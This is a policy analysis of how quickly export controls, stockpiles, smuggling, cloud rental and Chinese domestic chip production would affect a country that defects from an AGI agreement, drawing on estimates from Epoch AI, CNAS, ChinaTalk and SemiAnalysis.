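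In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was still only a bill, one of several chip measures that Congress might attach to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed these measures on the day of Huang's hearing. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65%. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require tracking. If the bill became law this month and the department used all of that time, the requirement would come 31 months after the bill was introduced. Rehman also notes that the department could choose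 periodic audits over location signals, and that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence.

### Which delays a sudden embargo would avoid

A total embargo on a defector would largely avoid some of the causes of delay in these controls.

Thresholds are the clearest case of a problem that a total ban would mostly avoid. CSIS describes the American approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence", which meant blocking the most advanced chips while American companies went on selling the rest. That policy needs a threshold, and engineers can design chips to fall just below it. If the defector may not have AI chips of any speed, Nvidia gains nothing by making a slower one. HBM also would not have stayed off the list for 26 months if the aim had been to stop everything. The partners would still have to decide whether to ban graphics cards for video games, since those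 can also run AI models.

Policy reversals also happen mostly in peacetime, though perhaps less so than one would hope. Ya Libnan reports that the H200 decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. A government that had just watched a partner expel inspectors from an AGI project would be less willing to trade. But an embargo would cost chipmakers more than the H20 rule did, so they would keep lobbying, and the defector would have strong reason to offer concessions in return for chips.

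Getting allies to agree could be faster or slower than it was in 2022, when the United States acted before persuading others. The Netherlands agreed in March 2023 to restrict its more advanced DUV machines, the older kind of lithography equipment, and its rules took effect that September, eleven months after the American ones. Partners in an AGI agreement could settle the terms of a cutoff in advance and save most of that time. If one of them hesitated, the United States could still apply its own law to foreign products made with American technology, as it did to TSMC's chips for Huawei. However, CSIS warns that weak governments in allied countries and heavy-handed American trade policy could undermine cooperation. The agreement would also have to include the countries that chips pass through, as well as those that make them.

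Even if the partners give no warning, a defector can place its orders before it breaks away, because it chooses the timing. The partners can act with little or no notice. The H20 letter took effect on the day it arrived, and the November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS filed it.

Enforcement would probably get harder under an embargo, because a buyer who can no longer get an H20 or an H200 with a licence has more reason to pay a smuggler. Tang and Tran expect the same kind of shift if governments restrict rented computing while buyers can still find some physical chips. A total ban does make suspicious cargo easier to recognise, because no AI chip should be going to the defector. But it doesn't help an inspector in Malaysia who has to guess where a legal delivery to a local company will be in six months.

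Since the middle of 2025, Beijing has held back purchases that Washington would have allowed, to protect its own chipmakers. A defector racing to build AGI would take every chip it could get. China's low chip imports over the past year and a half are therefore weak evidence that a cutoff would work against a determined buyer.

If the rules were drafted in advance, the legal part of a cutoff could take from a day to about four months, depending mainly on how much leeway the partners give existing contracts. If the defector's stock of chips was growing 2.5 times a year, a 30-day exemption for goods in transit would let it add as much as 8% after the order, and 120 days, like those the United States gave Huawei's suppliers, would let it add about 35%. The additions could be larger, because a defector that had planned its exit would have ordered more than usual.

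## Installed chips and stockpiles

Any chips a defector acquires during a grace period add to those it already has. The existing stock is very large in the United States, sizeable in China and small nearly everywhere else. At the end of 2025, the United States held about 75% of the most advanced AI compute, or about 15 million of roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by a Taiwanese news service (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The United States also received 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, so its lead is still growing.

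China's stock is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that Chinese companies have a little over a million H100e, but it leaves out smuggled chips and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in another 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, built up a total from each source of supply:

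| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | After a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Keeps running |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Keeps running |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | Keeps running |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Lost once the owners stop renting |

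The total is 2.8 million chips, but only the first three rows are chips inside China, and they add up to 1.8 million. That is close to Epoch AI's 2 million, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took its counts of Huawei chips and most legal imports from Epoch AI. A companion article's estimate is a better check on the total, because it was worked out from what Chinese AI models need for training and use, and it is also roughly 2.8 million.

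These figures are now a year old. If China has kept the roughly 10% share of world compute that Epoch AI estimates, and the world's stock grew at the recent pace to about 32 million H100e by mid-2026, China would have had about 3 million H100e by then. Its share is larger, at 18%, when measured by number of chips.

China's total stock of compute at the end of 2025 was about the size of OpenAI's, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone was using more than a million H100e. A defector in China would start with enough compute for a serious project only if it could use most of the country's compute for one effort.

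### How concentrated the chips are

China's chips are widely dispersed. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much power its computers could use. Moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running. They then matched the opening dates to Huawei's chip sales, assuming that a chip takes about four months to go from sale to use.

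Horinger has about 81,000 H100e by this method, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Nearly all of it comes from about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth about 0.76 H100e. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has over 1.1 million H100e, about 14 times as much as Horinger and more than half of what all of China held at the end of 2025. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

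Horinger will not catch up soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 104,000 H100e when another building opens this month, and 141,000 with one more building in early 2028. Buildings there have taken about two years on average to go from the start of shell construction to full operation. So even a defector with stockpiled chips may have nowhere to run them together.

### How long installed chips last

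*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 model, gives the best public measurement of how often chips fail in a large training run. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Problems with the chips, including their memory, caused about 59% of those stops. Even so, the run was doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

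That is about 250 chip faults, equal to 1.5% of the chips in under two months. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would be about 10% a year. The true figure is probably lower, since a restart or repair fixes many faults. Even at 10% a year, a defector would still have 81% of its chips after two years without replacements. If its compute would otherwise have grown by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would then have 13% of the compute it would have had without the cutoff, compared with 16% if no chips had failed.

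A big training run needs spare chips on hand, because one failed chip can stop all the others. If a cluster of 100,000 chips lost 10% a year, it would need 10,000 replacements annually. A country with many more chips of the same model could take replacements from less important data centres, though this would hurt its businesses somewhat.

Losing the manufacturer's engineers could hurt more than losing its spare parts. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, and that outsiders don't know how easily other engineers can fix them. After a cutoff, the same would apply to every Nvidia chip in China, though Chinese engineers would at least have had several years of practice repairing them without Nvidia's help. China could also fall back on Huawei's chips and engineers, but the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, considers those chips less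 reliable, with software that malfunctions often and is hard to fix.

Chips usually become outdated before they break. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found that developers have used recent generations to train leading models for roughly four years on average. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and dates from 2022. IFP expects future generations to be used for leading models for less time, because Nvidia now releases a new one about every year instead of every two or three.

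The four-year figure describes companies that can buy something better. A defector that can't would have to keep using its old chips, at a higher cost. IFP calculates that a training cluster of H200s, the last major Hopper chip, costs about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of Nvidia's newer B300s. The gap would widen if developers learned to train large models in 4-bit arithmetic, because the B300 is three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, while Hopper chips cannot do 4-bit arithmetic.

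A government that believes it is racing for AGI would probably readily pay 50% more. Ageing chips would therefore do less to stop the defector than to make it fall behind rivals who keep buying new ones.

### Buying ahead of a rule

A country that expects a cutoff can also stockpile chips, or the parts to make them. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend chips from TSMC, in violation of the export controls. Huawei used them to keep production going while SMIC was still learning to make the dies in quantity.

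The memory came mostly from Samsung. BIS announced its memory ban on December 2, 2024, but did not require full compliance until December 31. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, out of a total of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

How long these stockpiles could last depends on how fast Huawei uses them. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Each 910C takes two dies and eight stacks of memory, while the older 910B takes one die and four stacks. Production in 2025 would therefore need about 120,000 dies and 490,000 stacks a month.

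| Stockpile | Size | Months of output at the 2025 rate | When SemiAnalysis expected it to run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies from TSMC | 2.9 million | 24 | By about June 2026 |
| Foreign memory, all suppliers | 13 million stacks | 27 | End of 2025 |
| Memory Samsung shipped in the December gap | 7 million stacks | 14 | Part of the above |

Both stockpiles were expected to run out sooner than the months of supply suggest, partly because Huawei was already using them up in 2024. But the memory may have lasted longer than SemiAnalysis thought. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026, three months after SemiAnalysis expected the memory to run out. Those chips needed about 9.7 million stacks of memory, so more than 3 million should have been left. Other Chinese chip designers may have used the rest.

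One month's notice let China stockpile 7 million stacks, enough for about 860,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 650,000 H100e. That is three times the computing power of all the H20s China imported while BIS left them uncontrolled, and about as much as Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

Stockpiling memory before a ban would be harder now. SemiAnalysis blames the earlier stockpiling on the American government and the press, which signalled the ban many months ahead. But Samsung also had memory to sell, because it had failed to win much business from Western makers of AI chips. Memory is now so scarce that a defector would have to outbid Nvidia for any large extra order, and the partners might notice. The partners should still announce a ban and enforce it on the same day.

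A defector has to package stockpiled parts into chips and install the chips before they add any compute, so the stockpile acts like a continuing flow of deliveries that lasts until the parts run out. With two years of parts, a defector could keep adding compute throughout the period in which the partners hoped its compute would stop growing.

Chinese companies can also stockpile chipmaking machines, though these take longer to be useful than finished chips. Japan and the Netherlands have often taken six months to match new American controls, or have not matched them at all, and Chinese companies have used the time to rush-order years' worth of equipment. CXMT, China's main memory maker, stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List, but the United States did not list it.

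Finished chips would help much sooner. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting shipment to the mainland. They would equal about 30% of China's compute at the end of 2025. They remain there only because Beijing is reluctant to approve large imports, a policy it could drop in a day. However, Nvidia's reported autumn sales to China would cover only about 90,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with the Reuters figure. Foreign governments can no longer stop the chips already in Hong Kong, however many there are.

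### Pooling the chips into one project

A defector's chips belong to many companies, most of which use them to serve customers, but a government could order the companies to hand them over. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that if the American government did this and spent about $244 billion a year, the same share of national income as the Apollo programme at its peak, it could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. That would be enough to train a model with about 2 × 10^29 operations in 100 days, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took.

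Most of that growth would come from new chips, which a defector could not buy, but it could still consolidate the compute it already had. Berg and Ho estimate that combining American compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much, and put it about a year ahead of schedule. Their total for 2027 now looks low, because the United States already had about 15 million H100e at the end of 2025. At the recent rate of growth, the country would have passed 27 million in the summer of 2026.

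The same method gives a rough idea of what a Chinese defector could do without another chip. Assume, as Berg and Ho do, that a 100-day run gets 40% of the chips' on-paper speed:

| Chips used | H100e | Operations in 100 days | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger alone | 81,000 | 5.5 × 10^26 | 26 times |
| All chips in China, end of 2025 | 2 million | 1.4 × 10^28 | 650 times |

Horinger alone could support a training run slightly larger than Grok 3's, which used about 4 × 10^26 operations and was the largest known when Berg and Ho wrote in July 2025. China's pooled stock could support a run about 34 times as large as Grok 3's. Both figures are upper limits. The second is well out of reach in practice because different makers' chips do not easily work together in one run, and China's stock mixes chips from Nvidia, Huawei and at least nine smaller Chinese designers.

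How long pooling would take depends on whether the chips have to move. Berg and Ho do not estimate this, but evidence from individual data centres gives some idea. Experiments and AI agents can run on chips in different places, so a government with firm control over its companies could probably reassign much of their computing capacity within weeks. For a single giant training run, it would have to link distant sites or move the chips to one place. Epoch AI allows three months to fill a finished building at Horinger with servers. xAI built the first Colossus from scratch in just over four months, though Berg and Ho say that 16 months would normally be impressive for such a project.

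Electricity could also be an obstacle. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100e, and at that rate 2 million H100e would need about 4 gigawatts. Berg and Ho cite an earlier estimate that a power plant of more than 3 gigawatts takes around five years to build, though they think a determined American government could avoid that wait by taking over planned or existing plants. China has plenty of electricity but would still have to bring enough of it to one place. Gathering the best few hundred thousand chips is more realistic than gathering all of them.

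A project also cannot make full use of a sudden increase in compute straight away. Berg and Ho warn that developers have to scale up through experiments and trial runs, which take time however many chips are available. A defector that planned ahead could do much of this work before it broke away, by steering its companies towards the same sites and the same kinds of chip. In a joint project with inspectors, unusual movements of chips between data centres might be one of the few early signs that a defector was preparing to leave.

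## Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smuggled chips may make up a third of the stock that a defector in China would start with. Chinese companies also rent about a million H100e abroad, over the internet. A defector would try to keep both supplies going after an embargo.

### How the chips reach China

Most smuggled chips pass through a buyer in a country where American rules allow the sale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two main routes. In the first, shell companies in third countries buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company, which rents out computing power, and use it to order large volumes directly from server makers. The company runs some of the chips itself and diverts the rest.

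The last step, selling the chips inside China, is done fairly openly because it is legal. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers this data unreliable. Demand was strong because Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips. Of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025, just two were trained on Chinese hardware.

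The biggest known smuggling case involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors accuse several people connected with the company of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI puts the total at about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, all from April and May 2025. It states that the front company had no capacity to store or use most of what it bought.

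Inspections did not stop the trade. Supermicro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. They also allege that a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, helped swap serial-number stickers the night before a US government inspection that December. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and faces sentencing in September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia.

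The other big case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100e, but nobody has shown publicly that they went to China.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia cut Megaspeed off the next month, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 over suspected false declarations in server purchases.

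Then the American case slowed down. According to a New York Times account summarised in Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigating agents in August 2025, some officials feared that the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. A Commerce official told the Times that the agents' superior had told them to follow procedure strictly. In November 2026 the two departments confirmed that Justice was leading a criminal investigation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges by 1 December.

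Two years of investigation have produced no public charge, but Nvidia stopped its sales within about a month of the government's request for records. During a breakout, partners could not wait for a conviction. They would have to stop deliveries on suspicion alone and accept that they would sometimes cut off an honest company.

In a smaller case, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", and this is the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China, which would be about 600 chips at the usual eight per server.

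C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for smuggled chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most with ties to the government and the defence industry, bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 440 chips at the price the universities and institutes paid. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, and they account for well under 1% of the smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates.

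### Estimating what nobody declares

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods, one counting chips that leave the legal supply chain and the other counting chips on sale inside China. The two should give roughly the same answer, because every smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold.

The diversion method starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, involving about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine tenths of that. Epoch AI then makes two adjustments in opposite directions. One lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. For this adjustment, Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips, then subtracts about another 20%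 for inaccurate reporting.

Epoch AI then raises the total to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found 10% to 80% of the trade, with a central estimate of about 25%. No one has measured this rate, so Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It thinks chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier shipments.

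A rough calculation with the middle values shows how the method works:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro, three quarters of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed, half of 111,000 | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 |
| Total after taking off 20% for inaccurate reporting | 153,000 |
| Total if investigators detected 25% of the trade | 612,000 |

Epoch AI ran thousands of such calculations with randomly drawn values and got a median of about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The result depends most on the detection rate. With a detection rate of 10%, the same 153,000 would imply a total of 1.5 million, and with a rate of 80%, only about 190,000.

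The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, based on press investigations that found about 70 to 100. Each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then added chips that companies smuggle in for themselves, which it put at about 18% of the total. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

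The final estimate is a weighted average of the two results. Averaging narrows the range, but that is fully justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. The errors may be related, since both methods rely heavily on press reports and may count some of the same chips. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than Epoch AI's range.

Its figures are higher than those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, but the ranges overlap a great deal:

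| Period | Other estimate (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total to end of 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the gap between the estimates comes from the kinds of chips each organization assumed were smuggled. CNAS estimated that about 136,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and Epoch AI estimated 169,000, but Epoch AI thought more of them were H100s and H200s and fewer were older models. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, while ChinaTalk assumed more were H100s. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from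 CNAS.

Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Customs figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap this large, through a single country, makes the low end of the range harder to believe.

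### How fast smuggling grows

Smugglers responded quickly when the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that they sold more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in China between then and July. One dealer alone reportedly sold almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI converts the total to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. That is about 15,000 H100e a month, roughly the rate at which China had been importing H20s.

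Some of those sales continued an existing trade. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had already brought in about 50,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2024. But demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted the H20 restriction in July, which suggests that buyers had been using them as a substitute for H20s. The dealers, shell companies and foreign suppliers already existed in April, so they could take bigger orders within weeks, but a country without such a network would need longer.

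Newer chips also help smugglers, because each chip has more computing power. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, the average smuggled chip had 0.9 H100e of computing power in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025. The number of chips smuggled rose by two thirds, but their total computing power tripled.

Smugglers depend on a few big suppliers. Two buyers, both now under scrutiny, handled most of the known volume if the allegations are right. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries should also make it harder to set up another company like Megaspeed. But CNAS estimates that three reported deals probably earned smugglers $140 million, more than twice what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year.

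### Rented chips

A company that rents chips abroad sends its data and programs to someone else's data centre and downloads the results, which can include the weights of a model it has trained there. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models this way in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot. The report's sources described a steady shift abroad since April 2025. The restriction on the H20 thus encouraged renting as well as smuggling.

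American law generally allowed a Chinese company to rent thousands of Blackwell chips, even though it could not legally buy them. Export controls apply when someone sends goods, software or technology to a foreign user, and a rented chip stays where it is. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access alone is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Cloud companies still had to screen out customers on sanctions lists and certain forbidden uses.

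Congress has tried to change this for more than two years. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in 2024, but it died in the Senate without a vote. The House passed a new version, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence when someone from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea rents controlled chips. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that it was still before Congress at the end of July. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

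In November the Trump administration issued a rule without waiting for the bill. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came out within days of Jensen Huang's resignation as head of Nvidia. It uses existing powers to control the supply of physical chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies, and still does not treat renting as an export.

Morrison Foerster points out that the rule's limit of about 760 H100s applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's work over several connected sites. A Chinese company could still rent from unconnected operators, but it would need more than 1,300 data centres, each just under the limit, to reach a million H100e, and it could not easily use them together for one big training run. A more promising loophole is the exemption for commercial recommender systems,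 the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The same chips can train language models, so someone has to check what they are running.

The rule is weaker against data centres that already have their chips. If they miss the February licensing deadline, they only "face future export restrictions", which matter less to an operator that has all the chips it wants than to one that needs more from Nvidia. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

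Chinese companies began to change their plans almost at once. On the day the rule took effect, Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its data centre expansion abroad, according to Chan's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that by 2 December the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. It won't be clear until at least February how much rented compute they lose.

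### How much they rent, and how quickly they could lose it

By ChinaTalk's central estimate, China was renting 1.03 million H100e at the end of 2025, more compute than it had from any other single source. The rental market was large enough to supply this. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by then were open to commercial renters, so Chinese companies would have been using about 11% of the market.

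The partners could take away rented chips much faster than they could make installed ones useless. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, while a smuggled chip in Shenzhen will keep running for years. By ChinaTalk's figures, China would lose 37% of its compute on the day its companies lost all rented access. If its compute would otherwise have grown by a factor of 2.5 each year, stopping deliveries alone would take six months to leave it with 37% less than it would have had. The partners could also use the freed rental chips for their own AGI project.

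A government that wants to keep some control over AI chips has reason to prefer renting them out over selling them, because the supplier can cut off a renter's access. A government that depends on rented chips therefore has more to lose by defecting. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, writing for CNAS, have argued that the United States should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them.

In practice, the cutoff might take longer than a day. The November rule gave existing services 90 days, and a defector could finish a training run in that time. The cloud company must also know who its customer is, which is harder when the customer uses a front company. If a Chinese company owns the foreign data centre, it won't cut off its own access, so the host government would have to seize the site or shut off its power. An agreement could settle these matters in advance, but only if the countries that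 host the data centres are part of it.

Even after an instant cutoff, a defector would keep every model it had downloaded and everything its researchers had learned from their experiments. A million rented H100e do as much work in a year as the 2 million H100e inside China do in six months. A government planning to defect could therefore finish its most demanding work abroad first, although the chips' owner or an inspector might notice an unusual training run.

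### What either leak could supply after an embargo

Rented chips probably could not sustain a breakout once the partners were trying to stop it, because a cloud company would be likely to notice a customer big enough for a large training run. Renting small amounts through many front companies would be easier to hide and could still be useful for experiments or AI agents. If a defector secretly kept access to 1% (an invented figure) of the 9 million rentable H100e, it would have 90,000, slightly more than Huawei's whole data centre at Horinger has.

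Smuggling would be harder to stop, but its effect depends on how long the project takes. Suppose China broke away with the 2 million H100e it had at the end of 2025, and smugglers kept delivering 480,000 a year, Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025. The table compares this with a China that had never smuggled in any chips and so had only 1.34 million. It assumes that the project uses every chip in the country and that new chips start running immediately.

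| Work needed, in years of computing by 2 million H100e | No smuggling at all | Smuggling only before the embargo | Smuggling before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.5 months | 3 months | 2.9 months |
| 1 | 18 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 2 | 36 months | 24 months | 20 months |
| 5 | 90 months | 60 months | 42 months |

The chips smuggled in beforehand save the one-year project six months, while those smuggled in afterwards save it only about five weeks. On the five-year project, the chips smuggled in afterwards save a year and a half.

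The rate of smuggling after a total embargo could be quite different from the rate in 2025. A government racing for AGI would pay almost any price for chips and could use its intelligence services to obtain them. But the partners would be watching for that, and legal buyers already compete for every chip Nvidia can make. If smuggling ran at the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025, nearly 1.3 million H100e a year, the one-year project would take nine and a half months, which is a smaller saving than the chips smuggled in beforehand provide.

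Smuggling could matter more for a country with few chips of its own. A defector that started with 100,000 H100e could increase its stock by almost half in a year if it smuggled in a tenth of what China is estimated to have received in 2025.

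## Making chips at home: Huawei, SMIC and the memory shortage

A defector with its own chip factories could keep adding compute after deliveries and smuggling had stopped. Of the likely targets of a cutoff, only China makes AI chips on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, and that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Each chip needs dies, memory, packaging and software, and memory is the scarcest.

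### The die

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its circuits with DUV light. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, and prints much coarser lines. To get fine detail, SMIC splits the pattern for one layer into several exposures, each slightly offset from the last, a technique called multipatterning. Every extra exposure takes time on a scarce machine, and a small misalignment can ruin the chip.

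SMIC calls the result a 7 nm-class process, a name for a manufacturing generation rather than the size of any part. Its best version in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about twice as many, and Epoch AI expects that twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

Morgan Stanley expected only 30% of SMIC's AI dies to be usable at the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Yields are lowest for large dies, because defects are scattered across the wafer and a bigger die is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137 square millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70%, but an 800 square millimetre die with the same defect density would have a yield of only 12%.

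This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has smaller dies than the older 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them from TSMC, while the 950, which depends on SMIC, has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones, so Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. But the 950 is also slower, worth about 0.5 H100e compared with about 0.76 for the 910C.

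SMIC is also slow. According to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, JP Morgan analysts estimated that SMIC needs about six months to process a wafer and two more to package and assemble the chip. For the same generation, TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to process the wafer and 30 to 60 to package the chip, or four to five months in total. 3DTested suggests that SMIC has too few of the better machines or runs a less efficient factory. Multipatterning can't fully explain the difference, because TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines. A defector that ordered SMIC to switch from phone chips to AI chips would wait about eight months for the first additional AI chips.

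Analysts disagree about how many dies SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put its capacity for 7 nm-class and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of that capacity for them. For 2025, they expected about 2.5 million dies, enough for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs. JP Morgan expected SMIC to make only 600,000 to 650,000 large dies for Huawei that year and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026.

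Morgan Stanley is pessimistic about yield, but its figures still support the higher estimate of output. It expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mostly for Ascend chips. A wafer fits about 80 dies of the size used in the 910C, so a 30% yield would give about 2 million good dies a year. SMIC also has room to make more Ascend chips, since it still uses most of its advanced capacity for phone processors, which are smaller and more profitable.

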